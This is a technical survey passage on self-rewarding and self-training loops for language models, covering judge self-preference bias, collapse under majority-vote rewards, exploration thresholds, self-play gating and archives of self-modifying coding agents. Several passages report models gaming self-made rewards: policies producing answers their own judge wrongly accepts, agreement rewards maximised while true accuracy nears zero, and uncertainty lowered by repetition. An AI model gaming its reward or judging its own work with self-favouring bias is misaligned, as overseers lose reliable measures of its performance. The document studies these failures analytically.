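### Self-rewarding language models

A judge that reads each answer need not follow the vote. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues built a self-rewarding loop with Llama 2 70B.

1. Fine-tune the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer.
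2. Have a separate, fixed model write new prompts.
3. Sample four responses to each prompt from the current model.
4. Have the current model grade each response three times, with one point for each of five criteria such as relevance and clarity, and average the grades.
5. Pair the best response with the worst, discard ties, and train on the pairs with DPO.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the updated model.

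They measured progress with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Self-graded pairs in its last round of training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| First (human data only) | 0 | 9.94% |
| Second | 3,964 | 15.38% |
| Third | 6,942 | 20.44% |

The model's judgments also agreed more closely with human rankings after training, so its grades could improve from one round to the next. But the gains did not extend to mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and they expected the improvement to level off.

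Two rounds are too few to show whether such a loop locks in. The loop also wasn't fully closed, because Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training.

### When the chosen and rejected responses converge

Later work found that longer loops of this kind can stall. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the method for four rounds on Llama 3.1-8B and used GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected responses. As the model improved, its worst responses improved too. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of them became more alike.

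DPO's gradient contains the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, which is zero if the responses are identical. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the responses' internal representations. The constant can differ from pair to pair, so the proof guarantees that the learning signal vanishes as the distances shrink only if the constants don't grow at the same time. This makes the proof weaker evidence than the measured loss of contrast.

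The loop stops because the model can no longer produce a clearly worse response to learn from, which is a different failure from lock-in on a wrong answer.

To restore the contrast, Wang and colleagues also sample responses from the initial model and use the worst of these as the rejected response if it scores lower. They then train a temporary model on these pairs and use its best response as the chosen one if it scores higher. Two rounds of this method gave the Llama model a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for the original method with a similar amount of computation. The initial model's outputs play a role similar to that of old data in retraining, because later rounds can't change them.

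Wang and colleagues got worse results in one set of runs where they fine-tuned a model only on its own highest-rated responses. The win rate rose from 6.0% to 7.3% in two rounds and then fell to 5.6% by the fourth.

### Judges that favour their own outputs

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answer may be better, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses.

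*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, so a closely related model would not be a neutral judge either.

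However, much of this bias may cancel out in a self-selection loop. If a judge adds the same bonus to all of its own responses, the bonus disappears when DPO compares two of them or when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Self-preference distorts the loop only if some of the model's own responses get a larger bonus than others.

Familiarity could produce such a difference. *Who Judges Matters* reviews some research that links self-preference to perplexity. A judge that prefers predictable text would give its highest scores to the outputs the model already writes most often, which would bring back the rich-get-richer effect of a vote.

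*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. It compares judges' own outputs with other models' outputs of similar perplexity, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges favour their own. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a medical one. On the coding benchmark, it reached 1.88 for outputs the judges recognised as their own. The paper compares outputs between models, so it doesn't show how much the bias varies among one model's own responses.

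Self-preference bias doesn't cancel out when a loop compares responses from different versions of a model. In Wang and colleagues' method, the current model grades its own responses against the initial model's, and the bias could lead it to underrate the older ones.

### Confident errors

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a self-made reward rises with the model's confidence. It measures the error in the rewards as the average distance between the reward each sample received and the one it deserved. When a majority vote picks a wrong answer, this error is the share of that answer plus the share of the correct one, which is 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75 in the running example. The agreement reward has a smaller error, about 0.45, because it gives partial credit to both A, the wrong answer, and B, the correct one. If the policy later puts 0.90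 of its probability on A and 0.05 on each of the others, the error rises to 0.95 for the majority vote and 0.86 for the agreement reward, so partial credit helps much less once the model is confident.

Tan and colleagues separated the effects of different reward errors by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems with known answers and corrupting the true rewards in controlled ways. More error slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough error caused collapse. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones, as in the Python experiment. When the rewards followed the model's own majority answer more closely, training improved on problems where that answer was right and got worse where it was wrong.

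They then compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the DAPO problems. The table gives averages over six sets of competition problems.

| Reward | Accuracy of single samples | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| The model's own judgment | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Agreement share | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |

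Judging its own answers made the model much worse than it had been before training. The judge's scores depended less on the model's confidence overall, but they could still follow it closely on wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues may have seen gains because their task was different, since their model improved at following instructions but not at mathematics. Their model was also ten times larger and had been trained to grade using human-ranked examples.

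RLER, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, trains two copies of the model on different parts of the problem set.

- Both copies answer each problem, and their pooled answers determine the rewards.
- When the pool is confident, the reward is close to a majority vote. Otherwise it is closer to the agreement share, so minority answers keep some credit.
- When the pool is less confident, the method uses fewer of the samples that gave the majority answer.
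- After training, it merges the two copies into one model.

RLER nearly matched the answer key on single samples, and removing the second copy reduced its accuracy the most. But two copies of one model start with the same preferences, so in the running example both would favour A, and pooling their answers would not help B. Where the pooled majority was wrong, the average reward error fell from 65.5% with all the samples to a still large 50.5% with RLER's selection.

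None of the self-made rewards preserved variety. RLER's pass@8 was two points below the untrained model's, and the other methods lost more. Training with the answer key kept pass@8 roughly constant. In theory, this training should also favour the most common correct solution, but pass@8 may not show that effect because it measures variety only indirectly.

### A guarantee of confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from theory that the starting model's influence decays exponentially over repeated rounds, which appears to contradict lock-in. If that were true of the answers themselves, an early leader would have no lasting advantage.

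The reward in this theory is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response, rather than a judge's grade. Each round trains the model on this reward, with a penalty for moving away from the previous version. If the penalty has weight w, the ideal update raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/w and rescales the results to sum to 1.

With w = 1, each round squares the probabilities and renormalizes them, so the leader never changes. In the running example, A rises from 0.40 to 0.46 after one round, 0.58 after two, 0.73 after three and 0.986 after five, by which point B has fallen from 0.35 to 0.014.

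Fu and colleagues count a run as successful on a prompt if the final model gives a probability above 1 − δ to its own most likely response. By this standard the example is a success, although pass@1 has fallen almost to zero. Their theorem limits the share of prompts on which the model fails to become this confident. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

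where n is the number of samples per round and T is the number of rounds. The starting model enters through κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of its top response. In the example κ₀ is 2.5. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The set of models that training can reach contains the ideal result of each update.
- The top response to every prompt has a probability of at least c in every round.
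- The top response leads the runner-up by a log-probability gap of at least γ in every round, which excludes near ties.

The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with T, which is the basis for the claim about the starting model. But c covers every round, including the start, so 1/c cannot be smaller than κ₀. The first term is therefore at least as large as the second term's initial value. More rounds can at most halve the bound, and a starting model with low confidence still weakens the guarantee through c.

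For long responses, c is also tiny, because the probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities. The guarantee is then weak unless n is very large.

The theorem is thus compatible with lock-in, because it concerns how confident the model becomes, while the starting policy determines which response it becomes confident in. The theorem also does not explain the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose judge could rate a less probable response higher than a more probable one.

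### Checking answers that are easy to check

A model may still judge well if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After the model wrote an expression, they asked it in a second prompt whether the expression was correct and used its verdict as the reward.

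Both models reached higher accuracy this way than with a reward for confident text. The share of correct verdicts fell until around step 200, as the policy produced expressions that the judge wrongly accepted. It then recovered and stayed above one half, while true accuracy kept rising.

The recovery matters because the majority-vote runs on large problem sets showed no lasting recovery. But J can't be determined from the share of correct verdicts alone. If 60% of the expressions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 60% of the time, but its J is zero. The steady rise in true accuracy is better evidence that the verdicts carried information.

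The result also depended on the wording of the second prompt. The smaller base model learned with only one of two wordings. A version of that model already trained to follow instructions learned with both, rising from above 60% to over 80%.

He and colleagues classify this as an external reward because arithmetic determines whether a verdict is right. But the model still produces the verdict, and each update can change how it judges. The experiment shows that self-judging can work when the check is simple, though a program could have done this check.

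### Filtering the problems instead of the answers

Outside checks can also decide which problems a model trains on. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated this role from the reward's role in a self-play loop. The same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was prompted as a proposer to write short Python programs with inputs, and as a solver to predict their outputs. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver did badly.

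Pu and colleagues used a filter, which they call a gate, to admit a program to the training pool only if it ran and printed the same output twice. With the gate off, every readable program entered the pool. The solver's reward was based on either the true output or the share of 16 samples that agreed with its answer. The proposer's reward was based on the solver's success, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

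They repeated the experiment in a simple artificial language in which every accepted program has exactly one output. Before training, the model scored about 14% on Python and 53% on the simple language.

| Gate | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
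| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding true answers. A likely reason is that when a program has a definite output, independent attempts can agree on it, so the most common prediction is often right and J is positive. When a program has no definite output, the attempts can still agree on a stock answer. Pu and colleagues found that without the gate, the agreement reward on Python approached its maximum within about 200 steps while true accuracy approached zero.

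Without the gate, even true rewards didn't prevent collapse on Python. The pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering or on how the computer displays decimals, and the reward for predicting such outputs carries little information. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without the gate. That holds for Python but not for the simple language, which itself served the gate's purpose, so runs with true rewards stayed near their starting accuracy.

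They also report that when the solver was rewarded for agreement, collapse came sooner if the proposer had access to true outputs. They call this a paradox and suggest that clean, well-structured programs make it easier for the samples to agree. The only evidence is how quickly the Python runs collapsed. In the simple language, the run with true outputs ended with higher accuracy than the run without them.

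Pu and colleagues next let a fraction ε of the invalid programs through, using agreement as the solver's reward. At ε = 0.05, the gap between the reward and true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test programs barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% at ε = 0.20 but fell to 0.4% at ε = 0.40. An average over several kinds of test stayed near its starting level even at ε = 0.40, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

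This gate has J = 1 − ε as a classifier of programs, so accuracy collapsed while J was still 0.6. Pu and colleagues infer that self-play needs a J well above zero. But their J describes which problems enter the pool, while Rad and colleagues' J describes which answers earn a reward. A gate with J = 0.6 can admit enough ambiguous problems to make the J of the agreement reward negative, so the result is consistent with the threshold at zero.

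A leak was not safe even after the model had stabilised. In one run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then set ε to 0.05. Accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% under the strict gate. Some of the difference may be chance, because the run with the same leak from the beginning averaged 67% late in training.

The strict gate kept accuracy from collapsing, but late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the pool. This left little new material to learn from, and accuracy levelled off after about 440 steps. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a related loss of variety in Absolute Zero, an earlier self-play system that also checks answers by running code. The entropy of the model's policy fell steadily during training, but more slowly when the researchers stopped updating the model in its role as proposer.

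## How much exploration prevents lock-in

Under the agreement reward, the plurality answer eventually takes all the probability. An exploration term counters this by keeping some probability on the other answers. Mutation plays a similar role in evolution, where selection concentrates a population on one type and mutation keeps producing others. Adding mutation to the replicator equation shows how strong exploration must be to prevent lock-in.

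### Two thresholds

Suppose the training loss also pulls the policy towards the uniform policy, which gives each of n answers a probability of 1/n. Let c be the strength of the pull. For the agreement reward and the natural gradient, Hwang and Hwang obtain

p_i′ = p_i(p_i − Σ p_j²) + c(1/n − p_i).

The part with c acts like mutation. It takes probability from answers above 1/n and gives it to answers below 1/n.

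Now suppose one answer leads with share M, and the other n − 1 answers split the rest equally.

1. The leader's advantage over the average is M − Σ p_j² = (1 − M)(nM − 1)/(n − 1).
2. Selection therefore adds M(1 − M)(nM − 1)/(n − 1) to the leader's share per unit of time.
3. Mutation removes c(M − 1/n), which equals c(nM − 1)/n.
4. Setting the two equal and cancelling nM − 1 gives c = nM(1 − M)/(n − 1).

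At any share M, the leader grows if c is below this value and shrinks if c is above it. The curve rises from 1/n, where all answers are equal, to a peak of n/(4(n − 1)) at M = 1/2, and then falls to zero at M = 1. The outcome therefore depends on c in three ways:

- If c is below 1/n, only policies committed to one answer are stable.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), only the uniform policy is stable.
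- If c is between these values, both kinds are stable and the starting policy decides.

Hwang and Hwang prove that the two thresholds hold for both kinds of gradient, even when the trailing answers have unequal shares.

With ten answers, the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.278. At c = 0.2, the curve has two resting points, at 23.5% and 76.5%. A leader that starts at 20% shrinks to 10%, while one that starts at 30% or 99% ends at 76.5%. Exploration at this level therefore reduces the share of an answer that has almost taken over, but doesn't bring it back to an even 10%.

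Preventing lock-in takes the least exploration early, because selection is weakest when the answers are nearly equal. Holding back a leader that starts at 15% requires c above 0.142, and holding back one that starts at 30% requires c above 0.233. Once the leader has half the probability or more, c must exceed 0.278. To undo a collapse, exploration must push the leader back through one half, where selection is strongest relative to mutation. A developer who waits for a collapse before adding exploration therefore needs more of it than would have prevented the collapse.

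In the running example with three answers, the thresholds are close together, at 0.333 and 0.375. At c = 0.4, all three answers end at a probability of one third, so the correct answer B falls slightly from 0.35 and pass@8 stays at 0.96. Weaker exploration still helps. At c = 0.3, the policy locks in the wrong answer A at 0.72, but B settles at 0.14 and pass@8 is still 0.70. Without exploration, B's probability and pass@8 would both fall to zero.

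The required strength also depends on the reward. For ten answers and groups of 16 samples, Hwang and Hwang calculate thresholds of 0.088 and 0.243 for the agreement reward, and 0.363 and 0.766 for a majority vote. A setting that works for the agreement reward can therefore be far too weak for a majority vote.

Adding an entropy bonus instead of the uniform pull gives a similar pattern. With 16 answers and the agreement reward, its thresholds are 0.063 and 0.193. If either method is strong enough to leave only the uniform policy stable, it is unsuitable for open-ended problems, because a policy spread evenly over thousands of possible answers is useless.

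### Before or after the division

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so it matters whether a developer adds an exploration bonus before or after this division. Hwang and Hwang study a bonus for rare answers. If N of the G samples in a group give the same answer, each receives an extra reward of c·ln(G/N). In a group of eight with four As, three Bs and one C, the bonus is 0.69c for each A, 0.98c for each B and 2.08c for the C.

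Near collapse, a typical group that still changes the policy has seven As and one other answer. If the bonus comes before the division, each A receives 1 + c·ln(8/7) and the other answer receives c·ln 8. The other answer receives more when c exceeds 1/ln 7, or about 0.514. For a group of size G, the threshold is 1/ln(G − 1).

If the bonus is added after the division, the vote has a larger effect. The rewards in this group have a standard deviation of only 0.33, so dividing by it increases the other answer's disadvantage from 0.875 to 2.65. The bonus contributes 1.70c, so c now has to exceed 1.55. The division strengthens the vote most when the group is almost unanimous, which is when exploration is most needed.

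| Group size | Bonus before the division | Bonus after it, to prevent collapse | Bonus after it, to undo collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.514 | 1.375 | 1.554 |
| 16 | 0.369 | 0.938 | 1.526 |
| 32 | 0.291 | 0.705 | 1.674 |
| 64 | 0.241 | 0.565 | 1.946 |

The middle column is for free-form answers, where preventing lock-in after the division takes 2.3 to 2.7 times the coefficient needed before it. With ten fixed options, it takes 2.8 to 3.2 times. All these figures come from exact sums for policies with one leading answer and the rest equally likely, not from a general proof.

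A bonus applied before the division is almost all-or-nothing. If every trailing answer in a group is different, the group contains only two reward values, and the division removes the size of the gap between them. A bonus below the threshold then has no effect on the average update. For free-form answers, the bonus also has an upper limit. If c exceeds 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, even two matching samples receive less reward than samples that match nothing, and the policy spreads over answers that appear only once.

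Raising the sampling temperature does not act as exploration in this model, although it is a common way to get more varied samples. Sampling at temperature τ divides the logits by τ. If the training step uses the same temperature, the divided logits follow the same path as before, but τ² times more slowly under the ordinary gradient. In simulations by Hwang and Hwang, 62 of 64 runs collapsed onto the same answer whatever the temperature.

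A higher training temperature can even hasten collapse when the finished model runs at temperature 1, because the logits must be further apart for the training samples to be as concentrated as they would be at a lower temperature. In one simulated case, doubling the training temperature cut the time to collapse from 950 steps to 100. The theorem doesn't cover models that write out their reasoning, where temperature acts on every token and could change which answer is most likely.

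### From a small network to MATH-500

Hwang and Hwang tested the thresholds in three settings. The simplest was a small network that chose among 256 ordered actions for each of 32 inputs, as a robot controller might. Here the exploration term mixed each action with its neighbours. The predicted threshold for spread-out policies to stay spread out was 0.143, and they did so from 0.16 upwards with plain gradient steps and from 0.20 with the AdamW optimiser. The predicted threshold for collapsed policies to spread out again was 0.283, and they did so from 0.28 with both methods.

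When exploration was part of the loss, changing the learning rate by up to a factor of ten moved the amount of exploration needed to prevent lock-in by at most 9%. When the researchers instead applied exploration as a separate smoothing step after each plain gradient update, the amount needed rose in proportion to the learning rate, so a setting tuned at one learning rate would fail at a higher one.

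In the second setting, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter each. Hwang and Hwang started from a collapsed model and slowly raised the strength of the uniform pull. The theory predicted that the collapse would end at a strength of 0.243. It ended at 0.243 in three runs and at 0.240 in a fourth. When they lowered the strength from a high value, the model collapsed at 0.103 to 0.119, above the predicted 0.088. Noise could explain this early collapse, since a chance lead can carry the policy across the separatrix before the spread-out state becomes unstable.

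They also tested the bonus for rare answers with groups of 8 to 64 samples. Every run at 0.8 times the predicted threshold collapsed, and no run at about 1.2 times the threshold did. With groups of 64 and the bonus added after the division, a coefficient of 0.97 kept a spread-out model from collapsing but did not reverse the collapse of a model that had already collapsed. These results are close to the predictions, but because the questions mostly moved to the same letter together, each run is closer to one observation than to 64 independent ones.

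The most realistic test used free-form mathematics. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 problems from MATH-500, with eight samples per problem. They used the answer key to select problems so that the most common answer was wrong on about half of them. The table shows averages over five or six runs. A problem counts as collapsed if one answer makes up at least 95% of its samples, excluding problems that were nearly collapsed at the start.

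| | Collapsed problems | pass@1 | Majority of 32 correct | pass@32 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 35.4% | 53.7% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| No bonus | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Bonus of 0.6 before the division | 0.6% | 36.5% | 51.8% | 71.0% | 56.9% |
| Bonus of 0.6 after the division | 71.7% | 48.7% | 50.0% | 57.2% | 52.8% |

The same bonus prevented nearly all collapse when added before the division and almost none when added after it. In runs with other coefficients, the threshold fell between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it. These ranges contain the predicted values of 0.514 and 1.375.

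The bonus prevented collapse and made pass@32 15 points higher than training without it, but it made pass@1 12 points lower. Without the bonus, the model learned to give its majority answer nearly every time. This raised its pass@1, but a majority vote over 32 answers from the untrained model would have been slightly more accurate.

The last column shows the accuracy when a separate model scores all 32 samples and picks one. Here the bonus improved accuracy by 4.3 points over training without it, although six runs provide only modest evidence. But the untrained model did better than either trained version, so on this set of problems the bonus only reduced the accuracy lost in training.

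With a stronger bonus of 0.8 before the division, one of three runs stopped giving readable answers, and nearly all its responses ran to the length limit. Pass@1 averaged 24.3% in the other two runs, well below the untrained model's score.

### Why the minority answer cannot win

Exploration can keep B from disappearing in the running example, but it can't make B more common than A if it treats all answers alike. The uniform pull, the entropy bonus and the bonus for rare answers all treat answers alike, because they depend only on how common an answer is.

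Hwang and Hwang's proof uses this symmetry. Suppose A starts ahead and B catches up at some moment. Swapping the labels A and B at that moment would leave the policy unchanged. Because the training rule doesn't depend on the labels, the policy's whole path, before and after that moment, would also be unchanged by the swap. A and B would then have been equal from the start, which contradicts A's lead.

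When the plurality answer to a problem is wrong, the correct answer's probability therefore stays below one half, whatever level of exploration the developer chooses. The proof covers only the average path on a single problem, so lucky samples and shared parameters can still put the correct answer ahead. In the MATH-500 test, the model corrected 14.7% of its wrong majority answers with the exploration bonus and 9.9% without it, but with the bonus it also lost slightly more of its correct ones. Both differences could be due to chance.

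Keeping answer B in the samples is still valuable if something else, such as an outside check, can identify it later. For B to win during training, the reward has to depend on an answer's content and not just on how often it appears.

### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model rather than towards a uniform policy. This avoids spreading probability over nonsense, but it also preserves any preference the starting model has for a wrong answer.

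For a single problem, Hwang and Hwang show that the penalty's average effect on the logits has the same form as the uniform pull, with the starting probabilities in place of 1/n. In the running example with the agreement reward, a weight of 0.5 would keep the policy at about 56% for A, 27% for B and 17% for C. A weight of 0.001, the value Zuo and colleagues use in test-time reinforcement learning, would leave B with about 0.035%.

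GRPO also adds the penalty after dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. Hwang and Hwang cite an analysis by Vojnovic and Yun in which this makes the penalty's effective weight proportional to that standard deviation. The standard deviation shrinks as the samples become more alike, so the penalty weakens as the model nears collapse.

This account fits the tuning experiments by He and colleagues, in which a penalty weight of 0.005 barely delayed collapse. Hwang and Hwang did not train with a KL penalty, and their calculation treats a whole answer as one choice, while real penalties act on each token. The theory suggests that a much larger weight would preserve variety, but it would also limit whatever useful learning the votes provide.

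Early stopping limits how far the loop runs without changing it, so it can preserve a gain that would later disappear. The best checkpoints Ye and colleagues saved kept most of the improvement that an answer key would have brought, but choosing them required some checked answers.

One stopping time also has to serve every problem. Some problems will have locked in already, while others could still improve.

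### Rewarding novelty

Novelty rewards depend on the content of the samples. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang et al., 2025) introduces EVOL-RL, which keeps the majority vote but also rewards novelty. Responses that match the majority earn between 0.5 and 1, and readable responses that don't match earn between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, a response earns more if its reasoning differs from that of the other samples, which the method measures by comparing numerical representations of the texts.

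In EVOL-RL, a minority response can never receive a higher reward than a majority one. The novelty reward mainly protects different routes to the same answer and reduces the penalty on unusual minority responses. EVOL-RL also adds an entropy term to the loss and loosens GRPO's limit on large probability increases, so that rare, highly rewarded responses can become more likely faster.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on MATH-500 without answers. Neither AIME test was part of the training data.

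| | Before training | Majority votes | EVOL-RL | EVOL-RL without the novelty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 32.4% | 28.0% | 43.2% | 27.0% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 5.5% | 7.2% | 16.1% | 11.1% |
| AIME 2025, pass@16 | 30.0% | 29.9% | 41.9% | 34.8% |

EVOL-RL raised accuracy on single samples as well as on many, unlike the bonus in Hwang and Hwang's test. It also kept more correct minority answers available than plain majority voting did. Among MATH-500 problems with a wrong majority, the share with at least one correct sample rose from 45.3% to 55.5% between steps 40 and 105 under EVOL-RL, while it fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under majority voting. The set of problems with a wrong majority changes during training, so these percentages don't follow a fixed group, but pass@16 on the whole benchmark also rose under EVOL-RL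 and fell under majority voting.

The novelty reward explains only part of EVOL-RL's benefit. When Zhou and colleagues trained on AIME 2024 instead, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 only from 17.1% to 15.9%, while removing the entropy term lowered it to 6.6%. They also added all three changes to training with an answer key, where wrong answers aren't rewarded even if they are in the majority. Pass@1 on AIME 2024 still rose by 8.5 points and pass@16 by 12.7. A large part of EVOL-RL's benefit may therefore come from better exploration in general rather than from preventing lock-in on wrong answers.

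*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) proposes DARE, a method that can let a minority answer win. DARE replaces the vote with a reward based on each answer's share of the samples, divided by the model's uncertainty while writing those samples. It then adds a bonus of α(1 − s)(1 − u), where s is the answer's share, u is its uncertainty and α is a weight of at most 1. Finally, it drops the least likely answers.

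DARE's bonus can change GRPO training only if the answers differ in uncertainty. If they all have the same uncertainty, the reward s + α(1 − s)(1 − u) is an increasing linear function of s. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which removes the constant and the slope and leaves the same advantages as with no bonus.

Those differences can change which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose a group has four As with an uncertainty of 0.3 and three Bs with an uncertainty of 0.2. Dividing the counts by the uncertainties gives about 13 for A and 15 for B, so B wins. This helps if the model is more certain when it writes correct answers, as Du and colleagues report for many correct minority answers. It would hurt where the model is most certain of its mistakes. A model can also lower its uncertainty by repeating itself, as the earlier experiments with entropy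 rewards showed.

In tests, DARE raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 15.8% under majority voting to 19.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and from 24.0% to 26.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of four points is about one more problem solved. Across all five benchmarks, the average gains were 2.6 and 2.0 points, respectively. The main results cover only pass@1, so they don't show whether DARE preserves variety.

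### An entropy floor

*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Chen, 2025) treats all these remedies as versions of one mechanism. In its model, each round draws samples from the current policy, mixes in a fraction λ from a varied source called a reservoir, and fits the next policy to the mixture. The reservoir can be the uniform distribution, real data, human feedback or web search results. Chen proves that the policy's entropy never falls below λ times the reservoir's entropy, minus an allowance for fitting error.

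With exact fitting, this floor holds because a mixture's entropy is at least the weighted average of its parts' entropies. The floor is too low to rule out lock-in. For ten answers, a uniform reservoir and λ = 0.05, it is 0.115 nats. A policy that puts probability 0.955 on one answer and 0.005 on each of the others has clearly locked in, yet its entropy is 0.28 nats, which is above the floor.

Chen's result for a loop without a reservoir is also weak. It only limits the final entropy to about ln m, which for 100 samples would allow 100 equally likely answers. The Wright-Fisher model predicts that a single answer survives and how fast the others disappear. The allowance for fitting error also assumes that the slope of the entropy function changes at a limited rate, but this rate grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, which is what happens during collapse.

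The theory's prediction that the floor rises in proportion to λ is testable in principle, but most experiments could not refute it, because a measured entropy far above the floor would also be consistent with it. Chen's experiments mainly compare loops with and without a reservoir. They show that a reservoir increases variety in a small language model and in a generator of handwritten digits, but they don't test whether the floor rises in proportion to λ. Hwang and Hwang's thresholds are easier to refute because they are specific coefficients at which the outcome should change.

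In one of Chen's experiments, exploration did change which option won. A learner moved along a line with a small reward peak at −2 and a larger one at 4. It stayed at −2 when the entropy term had almost no weight, but reached 4 when the weight was 0.2. The reward came from outside the learner and was higher at the better peak, so it reinforced the move once the learner had explored that far. An agreement reward would have been highest wherever the learner already spent most of its time.

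## Archives of agents, rewritten prompts and stored memories

A self-selection loop can also run without changing the model's weights. An agent (a language model with tools and instructions for using them) can rewrite its own code, prompt or notes and then work from the version it kept. The kept items can accumulate like balls in an urn, but an urn with a fixed set of colours doesn't account for the new items that keep arriving.

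### Preferential attachment

Barabási and Albert (1999), in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, studied networks that grow one node at a time. Each new node links to existing nodes with probability proportional to the number of links they already have. They called this preferential attachment and used it to explain why a few web pages have far more links than the rest.

If each newcomer makes one link, a member's links grow on average like √(t/s), where s is its place in the order of arrival and t is the number of arrivals. The first member keeps about ten times as many links as the hundredth, however large the network becomes. But after a million arrivals it has only about 1,000 links, or 0.1% of the total. Early members keep their lead without gaining a monopoly because every link to an old member also gives a newcomer its first link.

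In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz (2000) make the probability that a newcomer links to a member proportional to k^γ, where k is the member's number of links. If γ is above 1, the same threshold as in Rubin's urns, one member ends up with links to nearly all the others. At γ = 1.5, for example, a dominant member with about t links has a weight of t^1.5, while the roughly t members with one link each have a combined weight of t. The chance that the next newcomer links to one of these single-link members is about 1/√t, which adds up to only about 2,000 such links over a million arrivals. If γ is above 2, the sum of these chances is finite even over endless arrivals, so from some point on every newcomer links to the same member.

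In *Competition and Multiscaling in Evolving Networks*, Bianconi and Barabási (2001) gave each member a fitness η and made its chance of gaining a new link proportional to η times the number of links it already has. The links of a member that arrives at time s then grow on average like (t/s)^(η/C), where t is the current time and C depends on the distribution of fitness. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is about 1.255. The hundredth member to arrive, with a fitness of 0.9, will then on average overtake the first, with a fitness of 0.5, once about 32,000 members have arrived. Late arrivals can catch up because the chance of gaining a link is linear in the number of links. With stronger reinforcement, as in the urns with γ = 2, a large enough lead can keep a fitter rival from catching up.

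### Archives of self-modifying agents

An archive of agents grows like such a network when each new agent is a modified copy of an old one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple coding agent and ran 80 rounds of modification. In each round, the program picks a parent from the archive, and a separate model usually reads the parent's record on a failed task and proposes a change. The parent makes that change to its own code, producing a new agent that attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The underlying language model stays fixed. Test suites score the new agents, so the agents do not grade the candidates they write.

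The probability of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. The first factor is 0.50 for an agent that solves half the tasks and 0.047 for one that solves a fifth. But ten working children reduce the stronger agent's weight to 0.045, slightly below that of the weaker agent with no children.

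For a single agent, each child makes another less likely, which is the opposite of rich-get-richer and corresponds to an urn with γ = −1. If the two agents competed alone and their modifications worked equally often, the stronger one would end up with only about three times as many children, even though its first factor is ten times larger.

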